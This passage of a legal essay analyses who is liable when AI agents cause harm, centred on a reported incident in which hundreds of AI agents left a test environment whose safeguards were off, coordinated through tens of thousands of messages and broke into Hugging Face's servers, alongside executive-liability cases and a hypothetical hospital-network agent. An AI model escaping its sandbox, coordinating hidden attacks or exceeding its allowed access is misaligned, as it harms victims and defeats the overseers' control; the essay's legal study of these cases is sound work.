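Combining what different employees know can prove more against the company. Suppose one engineer knows that a test will run without safeguards, a second knows that an earlier model escaped, and a third knows that the new model is better at hacking. Together they know that the test is dangerous, which helps to prove that the company was careless or even reckless. But combining their knowledge does not give the company an intention that none of them had. The rule also covers only what employees know, so it does not cover the contents of messages between AI agents that no employee has read. An investigation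 by METR, an AI evaluation group, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). More than 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate it.

### The Hugging Face attack under US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. It also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Most of what a prosecutor or Hugging Face would have to prove seems to be there:

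| Element | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| A computer that the act protects | Met. The act covers practically any computer connected to the internet |
| Access without authorization | Met by the agents. Whether OpenAI itself entered the servers depends on attribution |
| Information obtained, or damage or loss caused | Met. The agents reached internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face had to pay for a clean-up |
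| Intention to gain that access | Apparently missing. No employee is known to have wanted the agents to break in |

Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a human who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges, but nobody at OpenAI directed or even suggested the attack. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. When the break-in happened, OpenAI's staff apparently did not know that the agents had left the test environment. If employees had noticed the intrusion and let it continue, the company would be in a much worse position.

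In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he had planned and crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter computers without permission, even if he had not intended the damage. OpenAI's case differs because the company was surprised by the break-in itself.

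One part of the act punishes a person who intentionally gains access without authorization and recklessly causes damage. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a highly capable model the task of exploiting software flaws, with its safeguards deliberately switched off and some access to the internet. That is a reasonable description of recklessness, but recklessness here concerns only the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The firm adds that no court has yet decided how to measure intention when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

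Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, which he co-directs, quotes him as saying that the company would have to be at least reckless. He explains this as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. His definition is stricter than the usual one in criminal law, where recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk and near certainty counts as a form of knowledge.

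Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that after several such incidents, AI companies can hardly deny this knowledge. But knowing that models sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular test will end in a break-in. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a break-in and a company runs 5,000 independent tests, the chance of at least one break-in is over 99%. The company can be almost certain that one will happen, although each test is very likely to be safe. Courts do not normally treat this kind of statistical knowledge as intention. For example, a car manufacturer does not commit murder by selling cars, even though it knows that some of them will kill people.

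Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the act as it stands for a charge. He was also unsure whether amending it would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution works because it adds a human being with an intention, which the actual case lacks. Ohm himself thinks that intent requirements written for human beings could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). For civil cases, he would rely on state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

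Ohm also suggested that Congress let victims of attacks by AI agents sue the developers and operators under the hacking act, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Since victims can already sue under the act, a new right to sue would add little unless it dropped the requirement of intentional access. Ohm's other proposal, strict liability for cyber incidents that cause death or serious physical injury, would help the family of a patient who died when an agent shut down a hospital's computers, but not Hugging Face.

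### Treating the AI system as an employee

The most direct fix is to treat the AI system as an employee, as Diamantis proposes in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He would count an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for any civil or criminal harm the algorithm caused, just as it would be if a human employee had caused it.

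OpenAI clearly benefited from its test, which was meant to show what its models could do. Control is harder to establish, because an escaped model is out of control in the everyday sense. For the rule to be useful, control has to mean the power to design, monitor and stop the system, whether or not the company used that power well, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by supervising its systems badly.

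For a crime such as hacking, the court would also have to find that the system intended the break-in. Judges could infer this from what the system did, as they do with people. The agents worked out where the test answers might be, coordinated with one another and broke in. That is more than a thermostat does, but the court would still be assuming that behaving as if one had an intention is enough to count as having one, which Velasquez denies in the case of companies. Diamantis's repair therefore treats the AI system as an agent with aims of its own.

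Counting an AI system's acts and intentions as the company's can also make a company guilty when no human in it is guilty. That is acceptable if the company is an agent that can deserve blame. On the tool view of the firm, however, only people at fault should be punished, so convicting a company based entirely on a machine's intention would be a mistake, even if the company ought to pay for the damage.

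The repair might change less in practice than in theory. A commenter on an essay discussed below pointed out that federal prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by an ordinary employee, since Justice Department guidelines tell them to consider how widespread the wrongdoing was. It is unclear how the guidelines would apply to 700 agents. Wrongdoing by 700 human employees would clearly be widespread, but the agents were copies of a few models, so a prosecutor might see one flaw repeated 700 times.

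Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, also compares AI systems to employees, but to determine who should compensate victims. She calls them instruments that people use for their own benefit. By "agent" she means only something that acts for someone else, and she gives it no rights or duties. Because it cannot pay damages, the person or company behind it must. In an example she takes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, a rabbi is responsible for the golem, the clay creature of Jewish legend that acts on his behalf. Lior argues that comparisons with animals, products or slaves also lead to a human being who has control and has to pay. That person can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim usually can't do anything.

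Lior can treat the AI system as a tool because compensation doesn't depend on anyone's intention. But her rule is stricter than the one for human employees, which makes a bakery pay only if its driver did something wrong. An AI system has no legal duties, so it can't breach one. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless, and make the company pay only in that case. Or it could make the company pay for every accident, which Lior seems to favor, since she supports strict liability. She also accepts that it can be hard to identify who the system is acting for, and that it may be acting for more than one person. When the Australian's agent hacked the booking system, for example, it was acting for him, but a developer may have been earning money from every step it took.

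### Using the system as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI system's design and behavior as evidence about the people who made and used it, without making the system an employee or a legal person. In their hypothetical, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. To write it, CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user made a lawful request and knew nothing about the copying, and the developer can say that the system has plenty of lawful uses.

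In such a case, a court would treat how the system pursues its goals as evidence of intention, how well it predicts consequences as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. Good safeguards could therefore help a defendant. A diagram would then connect the system's behavior to the developer, operator or user whose decisions led to it. If the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for collecting as much data as possible and never trained it to check for copyright, the developer would bear much of the blame. If the user had switched off a copyright filter, the user would be more to blame.

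The method works best on safeguards when applied to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI switched off the usual ones, so the isolated environment had to make up for their absence. The method gives a less clear answer on foresight. The models could work out that another company might have the answers, but this does not prove that OpenAI did. Still, a careful developer might have expected a model that good at finding flaws to look for them elsewhere.

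The method is weakest at proving intention. The agents' persistence shows that training had made them persistent, and perhaps that OpenAI wanted persistent models, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to rob Hugging Face. If a court took the agents' goal as proof of the company's intention, it would in effect be treating the AI system as an employee. Used properly, the method treats the system as a tool that investigators examine for traces of human decisions, as they would examine the brakes of a crashed car. Such evidence can prove carelessness and sometimes recklessness, but the hacking act requires more. The case studies in *Operational Agency* cover a self-driving car accident, housing, hiring, policing and price-fixing, but not hacking.

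### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, as the tribunal understood it, would fail under this law.

The excuse matters because an independent human decision can break the link between a careless act and its result. If a shopkeeper leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to climb into the house next door, a court may decide that the burglar alone is responsible. Without AB 316, a developer might compare its escaped agent to the burglar. AB 316 treats the agent as a tool, more like the ladder.

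But AB 316 does not make the developer liable. If Hugging Face sued in California, it would still have to prove negligence, and OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that proving reasonable care may require records of testing, monitoring and human oversight that many organizations do not keep. AB 316 also has no effect on a federal hacking charge. The prosecution would have to prove intent whatever defenses the company could use, and OpenAI would argue that no human intended the access.

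### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Hawley and Murphy would change the hacking act. Roll Call describes their plan as making AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. At the September 30 hearing, Hawley said that an AI agent is ultimately a product and that the people who make it recklessly should be responsible. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley wants product-liability standards for developers.

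A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives more detail about the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

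Such a law would remove much of the intent gap for developers. OpenAI knew its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The court would only have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could explain that it had to switch off the models' own safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the dispute would be about the isolated environment and how well staff monitored it.

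The developer's part of the bill is stricter than Hawley's word "reckless" implies. A developer that should have known about a danger but didn't is negligent, not reckless. Because most advanced models can now do some hacking, nearly every leading developer should know that its own can. In effect, the bill would make it a crime to have unreasonable safeguards. Federal law already makes some negligence a crime, such as negligently polluting a river, but in the AI industry experts still disagree about which safeguards are reasonable.

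The operator's role depends on whether "recklessly" describes the operator or the AI agent. In Roll Call's account, the user is reckless in deploying the AI agent, which is treated as a tool. In 葉's summary, the AI agent is reckless, and the operator only has to know about it. A jury would then have to decide whether a machine had ignored a risk, which treats the machine as an agent rather than a tool. The first version is easier to apply because lawyers already know how to prove that a person was reckless.

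Reports differed on whether the senators had introduced the bill by early October. Targeted News Service carried a press release in which they "announced" it on October 1. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to. Even if Congress passed the bill, prosecutors could not use it against OpenAI for the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

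### Crimes without human fault

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, goes further than any of these repairs. It proposes treating a model's actions as the operator's own in criminal as well as civil cases. If a crime depends on intention, the court would ask whether the AI system had that intention, even if nobody at the company did.

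The operator of an AI system would be liable for what it does, even if another company trained the model or owns the computers. If Anthropic runs Claude on Google's machines, Anthropic would be liable. If Google runs the Chinese model Kimi on its own machines, Google would be liable. Someone who runs a DeepSeek model at home would also be liable. The essay argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm is fully responsible for it, because that party then has to reduce the harm and cannot use paperwork to avoid responsibility. But the developer can often fix a flaw from training more easily than the operator can, and someone running a model at home can do very little about it.

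The first objection in the comments compares an AI system to a dog. If someone's dog bites a stranger, the owner should pay the medical bills, and perhaps more if the dog has bitten people before, but the owner is not guilty of biting anyone. Similarly, a farmer whose cows wander into a neighbor's field pays for the crops they eat, but has not committed trespass as if he had walked in himself. The essay's author replies that an AI system is more like an employee than a dog. That is fair as far as abilities go, since no dog could plan the attack on Hugging Face. But the company would be the only one to punish for an AI system's break-in, whereas a human employee who breaks into another company's servers can go to prison, and the employer's conviction is based on that person's guilt.

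A second objection is that existing law already covers most of the cases that worry people. One commenter asked repeatedly for an example in which existing civil and criminal remedies together would deter a company too little but the new rule would deter it enough. The author suggested a model that steals a competitor's research, gives practical advice on a terrorist attack, or takes control of a car and crashes it. The victims of the theft and the crash could probably sue already, at least if someone had been careless.

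Another commenter imagined a freely available model that hacks its operator's enemies whenever it predicts the operator will get away with it. People who have heard rumors about this run the model and avoid learning more. These operators benefit from not knowing, but American courts can already treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. The case for the new rule is stronger when nobody suspected anything, but punishing the operator is also least fair in those cases.

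Criminal liability would fall unevenly too. The author expects companies to be fined and their chief executives to rarely go to prison. But a private individual could be convicted of hacking and imprisoned because of what a model did. The author would be more lenient with individuals. A commenter noted that individuals could protect themselves by setting up a limited company just to run the model. A large developer could do the same for its riskiest tests, and the rule would then deter it much less.

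The best argument for no-fault liability, which one commenter makes, is that a negligence rule can discourage companies from studying their models' dangers. Under no-fault liability, studying those dangers may save a company money by helping it prevent an accident it would otherwise have to pay for.

This argument supports strict liability for damages but does not require a criminal conviction. The essay's criminal rule could bring the problem back in another form. A prosecutor would have to prove what the AI system intended, and the best evidence would often be the company's records of how the system reasoned before it acted. A company that kept no such records, or trained its models to reason in a form nobody could read, would be harder to convict.

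## Holding managers, directors and owners personally liable

If a company is a tool, punishing it does not punish the people who used it. Limited liability also needs a justification, because it lets owners profit from the tool without paying for all the harm it does. Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into a company and collects $15,000 in dividends over ten years. The company then goes bankrupt, owing millions to people its product injured. The investor's shares are now worthless, but he or she is still $5,000 ahead.

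Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that limited liability is a human creation, like AI, and that society should decide how far companies can rely on it. He also rejects the idea that shareholders profit only after a company has paid everyone else. He says shareholders often recover their whole investment, and more, from companies that never fully compensate the people they harm.

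The usual defense of limited liability is that small investors cannot supervise the companies they invest in. If someone with $1,000 in each of fifty companies could lose her house because of any one of them, she would have to sell most of her shares. This argument is a good reason to protect people who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026, since its founders can outvote them. It is a much weaker reason to protect a founder who owns most of a company and runs it.

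Limited liability has never protected managers and directors from the consequences of their own wrongs. American law has five main routes to the people and companies behind a firm:

| Route | Who may be liable | Who usually brings the case | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal participation | Anyone who took part in the wrong | The victim | The victim |
| Responsible corporate officer | Officers who could have prevented a violation | A prosecutor | The state |
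| Failure of oversight | Directors and officers | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | The company |
| Veil piercing | Owners, including parent companies | A creditor or victim the company has not paid | The creditor or victim |
| Direct liability of a parent | A parent company that ran the harmful activity itself | The victim or the government | The victim or the government |

An invented company, Brightwater, shows how they differ. Brightwater sells an AI agent that maintains hospital networks. Its chief executive, Helen Marsh, owns 60% of the shares. The safety team warns her in writing that the agent sometimes restarts servers without checking what they do, and asks for six more weeks of testing. Marsh replies that a competitor is about to launch, and releases the agent anyway. A month later it restarts the server that runs an intensive care ward's alarms, and a patient suffers brain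 damage.

### Taking part in the wrong

An officer or director who takes part in a wrong is liable for it like anyone else, even when acting for the company. In a 1986 California case, a woman known as Frances T. lived in a condominium complex with a burglary problem and put up outdoor lights. The board ordered her to take them down. On her first night without them, an intruder attacked and robbed her.

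The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally. It held that directors can be liable if they ordered or took part in the harmful act, or if they knew or should have known about a danger under their control and carelessly did nothing. They are not liable merely because they are directors.

Personal liability works best against people who run small companies, where the person who made the mistake is often also the owner and manager. In a large company the victim has to connect a particular executive with a particular decision. Even a victim who can do this may settle with the company alone, because it has more money.

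The patient has a strong case against Marsh. Marsh knew about the specific danger and made the decision herself, and the written warning proves both. The patient would still have to show that six more weeks of testing would probably have prevented the accident. If a head of product had been in charge of releases and had ignored the warning without telling Marsh, the claim against her would be much weaker.

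### Officers who could have prevented a violation

In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a company that had shipped mislabeled and substandard drugs. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. The jury could not agree on whether to convict the company.

The Court explained the rule further in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park, who passed the problem to his subordinates. When the inspectors returned, the rats were still there. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to. An officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defense.

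Penalties can include prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster, two executives of an Iowa egg company, were each sentenced to three months over a 2010 salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, but it requires them to prove much less than they would in an ordinary criminal case.

Marsh would almost certainly meet the test, since she could have stopped the release with one email. But prosecutors would also need an offense that doesn't require intent, and most such offenses concern food, drugs, medical devices and pollution. An AI system that diagnoses patients may count as a medical device, so its maker's executives could already face this kind of charge. Brightwater's network agent probably doesn't. Prosecutors couldn't rely on the federal hacking act either, because it requires intentional access.

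The doctrine fits the tool view of the firm quite well. It holds people liable if they had control and failed to use it, and excuses those who had none. Its weakness is that it can make someone a criminal for ordinary carelessness or less.

### Directors who fail to watch

Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million in the 1990s after its employees made illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, ruled that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. He also said that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. Delaware courts now hold directors liable if they made no real attempt to create such a system, or created one and then deliberately ignored it, but not if they were merely careless.

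Claims became somewhat easier in 2019, with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject, although safe food was essential to a company that made only ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Strine, let the suit go ahead, and the case later settled for $60 million.

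Most of these suits still fail early. Those that survive usually settle, and the directors rarely pay with their own money. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a suit over the two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves.

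Model safety is as central to an AI company as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. If Brightwater's board had no way of hearing from the safety team, its directors would be in roughly the same position as Blue Bell's. If the board had a safety committee and Marsh hid the warning from it, the other directors would probably not be liable. Any damages the directors paid would go to Brightwater, so the patient would benefit only if Brightwater could not otherwise pay the patient's claim.

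Marsh herself could say that she took a business risk, and courts seldom punish executives for business risks that turn out badly. After hackers used a product made by the software company SolarWinds to enter its customers' networks, shareholders sued the company's directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had not broken any law or acted in bad faith.

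State AI laws may weaken that defense. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the law covered Brightwater and the company had promised the extra tests in its framework, Marsh would have knowingly broken the law by skipping them, and a court could treat that as bad faith.

### When the company is a mere instrument

Courts pierce the corporate veil when an owner has misused a company's separate status. One common test, the instrumentality test, uses language close to that of the tool view. The claimant must show that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no will of its own, that the owner used this control to commit fraud or another wrong, and that the claimant lost money as a result.

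In a 1966 New York case, a taxi had run over John Walkovszky. The taxi's company owned only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000. William Carlton, a shareholder, allegedly controlled ten such companies and ran them as one business. The court refused to make Carlton pay on those facts, because the law allows people to divide a business to limit their liability. Walkovszky needed to show that Carlton had ignored the companies' separateness and was running the business in his personal capacity.

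Robert Thompson, a law professor, studied nearly 1,600 decisions for *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991). Courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but only about 31% of the time when the claim was for a tort such as negligence. Thompson found no case in which a court had held a public company's shareholders liable this way. The percentages probably overstate a typical claimant's chances, because people with weak claims often don't sue.

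Marsh owns most of Brightwater and overruled its staff, but both are normal for a founder. If Brightwater keeps its own accounts, holds board meetings and has reasonable insurance, a court would probably not pierce the corporate veil. The patient's chances would be better if Marsh had used Brightwater's money to pay her mortgage and emptied its bank account before the release.

The tool view does not make veil piercing easier to apply. Courts use "instrumentality" for companies whose owners have abused them, but on the tool view every company is an instrument, including well-run ones. A supporter of the view should care less about whether Marsh held proper board meetings and more about whether she directed the release, which courts already consider under the personal participation doctrine.

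Strine would go much further for AI. If an AI system injured someone, a company's separate status would not protect whoever stood behind it. Liability would pass up the chain of ownership until it reached a company with human investors, human managers and enough money to pay. If no company in the chain could pay, the individual investors would have to. He worries that small tax havens will otherwise attract AI businesses by promising to protect their investors and managers. Argentina's bill might let an automated company name a shell company as its responsible person, and Strine's rule would prevent that.

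### Parent companies that run the activity

CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned a subsidiary that polluted a site near Muskegon, Michigan. A federal pollution statute makes the "operator" of such a site pay for cleaning it up. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is an operator only if it manages or directs activities connected with the pollution itself. Owning the subsidiary and choosing its directors is not enough. Because a parent that operates the site is liable for its own conduct, a court does not have to pierce the corporate veil to hold it liable.

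Many people hold jobs at both a parent and its subsidiary. The Court presumed that they act for the subsidiary when they run it, which makes these claims difficult. But one CPC manager had dealt extensively with the plant's pollution problems without holding any job at the subsidiary, so the Court sent the case back for a closer look at what he had done.

Suppose Brightwater belongs to a larger technology company, and the parent's head of research, who has no position at Brightwater, tells Marsh to skip the tests. The parent would then have taken part in the decision and could be liable for it. *Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, but the principle that a parent is liable for its own carelessness also applies to ordinary negligence. The parent would probably not be liable if it had only demanded higher profits from Brightwater.

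The same distinction matters for OpenAI, whose business consists of several companies under a nonprofit. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the OpenAI Foundation sets its subsidiaries' policies and publishes the specifications for how the models should behave. If this is true, the foundation seems to be running the activity. The allegations about OpenAI Global, another defendant, are mainly that it is the direct parent of the company that runs ChatGPT and benefits from that company's work. Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, that alone would not make OpenAI Global liable.

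### The claims against Sam Altman

Florida's lawsuit, filed on June 1, 2026, is also the most detailed attempt to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Nine of its ten claims are against Altman as well as OpenAI, including negligence, gross negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The tenth, fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone.

The Florida Attorney General's Office relies mainly on Altman's personal participation. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and approved the conduct that harmed users. The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI allegedly moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release and evaluated the model for one week instead of months. The state alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them". The complaint links the model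 to several users who later died or suffered serious delusions.

This is close to what Marsh did, but the evidence is thinner so far. Florida quotes an employee who said that "they" had planned the launch party before knowing whether GPT-4o was safe, but the quote does not show who made the decision. The state does not quote a written warning to Altman about the model. Much of the material about his character comes from a *New Yorker* article. The state will need emails, minutes or testimony to prove its case.

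According to another allegation, Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, and the board then found out that the panel had not approved all of them. If executives mislead a board that asks reasonable questions, the executives are more to blame and the directors less.

Florida's consumer law helps the state because it allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation can be willful even if the defendant only should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The product liability claims against Altman look harder to win, because a chief executive does not usually make or sell a product in his own name.

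Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) describes the attempt to hold Altman personally liable for the alleged deception as unusual. Texas also wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. Altman is also a defendant in private lawsuits in California (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court combined twelve of these lawsuits in February.

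Courts have decided very little about Altman's own liability. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026), but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Altman did anything wrong.

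Altman has won two other disputes, but neither has much bearing on safety. Daily Journal's *Court allows company claims to proceed in OpenAI v Ravine* (2025) reported that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed trademark claims against him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but let the claim against OpenAI continue. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's claims that Altman and Brockman had secretly turned OpenAI, which Musk co-founded as a nonprofit, toward making money. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it.

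The closest ruling on AI executives concerns Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, whom Megan Garcia sued along with the company over her son's death. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case, says the court refused to dismiss the founders because of their personal involvement in the product. That decision was about whether a Florida court had power over them, which they were still disputing three months later. *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports their argument that they had no connection to Florida and that there was no reason to pierce the corporate veil to create one. A settlement in January 2026 ended the case before trial.

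Other plaintiffs have left executives out. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), but they named no individuals. The groups want court orders, not damages. A court order against a company usually binds the executives who know about it, so naming them would have added little.

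### The case against personal liability

Personal liability can produce scapegoats. After an accident, a company has a reason to blame one manager, perhaps whoever had "safety" in their job title, and present everyone else as innocent. Prosecutors and attorneys general may also prefer famous defendants. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Altman is a leading competitor of Musk, who was supporting the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. The allegations may still be true, but this connection is a reason to insist on proof of what Altman himself decided. Requiring such proof at Brightwater would protect the safety team, whose written warning shows that it did its job.

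Managers might also become too cautious. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to the company and its customers and has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, an expected loss of $10 million. The release should go ahead, but the manager who must approve it would earn a $100,000 bonus and would lose her $15 million in savings if the harm occurred. Her expected loss is $150,000, which is more than the bonus, so she refuses.

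A rule based on fault partly solves this problem, because a manager who takes reasonable care would not normally have to pay. She may still fear that a jury will confuse bad luck with carelessness. A cap on her liability would reduce that fear, and Iwai would set it at what managers gained from the job. If she gained $5 million, her expected loss would fall to $50,000 and she would approve the release. Insurance would reduce the fear further, but if it covered everything, liability would give her little reason to be careful.

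A serious objection to making safety officers liable for every accident is that careful people may refuse the job, leaving it to people who worry less. But careful people also leave when executives can ignore them without consequences. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as the Florida Attorney General's Office recalls. Holding the person who overrides a warning liable should make safety jobs more attractive.

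### Assigning responsibility in advance

The hardest objection is that no individual in a large company may be at fault, as when three teams separately test, connect and approve a model and none of them sees the danger. Regulators had a similar problem with banks after the 2008 financial crisis. They struggled to show which executive was responsible because committees had made many of the worst decisions.

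Britain responded in 2016 with the Senior Managers Regime, which works as follows:

1. The law lists the important management roles, and the bank gives each to a named person whom the regulator must approve.
2. That person has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for.
3. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator asks whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent it.
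4. If the regulator proves that the manager did not, it can fine the manager or ban them from similar jobs.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier running the new system was ready. Regulators had to show that checking the supplier was his job and that he had not done enough, but not that he had caused every fault.

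A similar law for AI developers could require each company to name the executives responsible for releases, internal tests and incident reports. In the example of the three teams, the executive in charge of releases would have to check that staff had tested the model with the same internet access customers would give it. For a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a named executive would have to approve switching off the safeguards and make sure someone was monitoring the isolated environment.

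The person held responsible must have real power over the decision, or the regime would only name a scapegoat in advance. A head of safety who can write warnings but cannot delay a release should not be responsible for the release. At Brightwater, Marsh would be responsible and could not then claim that the decision was someone else's. The regime also needs a regulator with enough expertise to judge which steps are reasonable, which is harder for a new AI model than for a bank's computer system.

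Some accidents would still happen even though every responsible manager had taken reasonable steps. In those cases no manager should pay, and the victim would have to rely on a claim against the company.

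## When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

A claim against a company is worth only what the company can pay. If a court awards $10 million to the patient whom Brightwater's agent injured, and Brightwater has $4 million, including its insurance, the patient cannot collect the other $6 million. A defendant that cannot pay the full award is called judgment-proof. This also makes accidents more likely, because a company that will never pay the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it.

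### A $50 billion accident and a $2 billion company

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets is planning a project that has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so removing the risk would be worth up to $50 million. But the developer can lose only the $2 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $2 million. If it considers only its own money, it will spend at most that much on prevention.

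*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. If the project would earn the developer $10 million, it will go ahead even though the expected harm is $50 million.

This problem affects strict liability and negligence to different degrees. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the accident, and a court would consider any developer without it careless. The safeguard would prevent $25 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying at every price in the table.

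| Price of the safeguard | Developer's choice under strict liability | Developer's choice under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Buys it | Buys it |
| $1.5 million | Leaves it out | Buys it |
| $10 million | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer only $1 million, because the developer would still have to pay if the accident happened anyway. Under negligence, it saves the full $2 million, because a careful developer owes nothing. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence leads to proper care at some levels of wealth where strict liability does not. At $10 million, however, neither rule does. Victims also do badly under both rules, because a careful developer owes them nothing under negligence and a liable one can pay only four cents for each dollar of harm.

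Even a much larger company could be unable to pay for the harm. The value of its shares depends on the profits investors expect, so an accident that led governments to shut down its models would destroy much of that value just when victims needed it. Joint liability can add an operator's assets to the developer's, but few operators have tens of billions of dollars to spare.

If an AI system killed most people or brought down the government, there would be no court to award damages and perhaps nobody to claim them. Even the richest developer can therefore expect to pay nothing for such a catastrophe. Its managers would still have a selfish reason to avoid one, since they would suffer too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the harm. The threat of damages could help only indirectly, if precautions against smaller accidents also happened to prevent the large one.

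### Splitting a business into small companies

A business can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose, as William Carlton allegedly did by dividing his taxis among ten companies. Suppose each company's two cabs and their licenses were worth $30,000. A single company with all twenty cabs would have risked $300,000 in any accident, while the divided business risked only $30,000 and one company's minimum insurance. New York taxi owners also borrowed against their licenses, so lenders often had a claim on the licenses ahead of any injured pedestrian.

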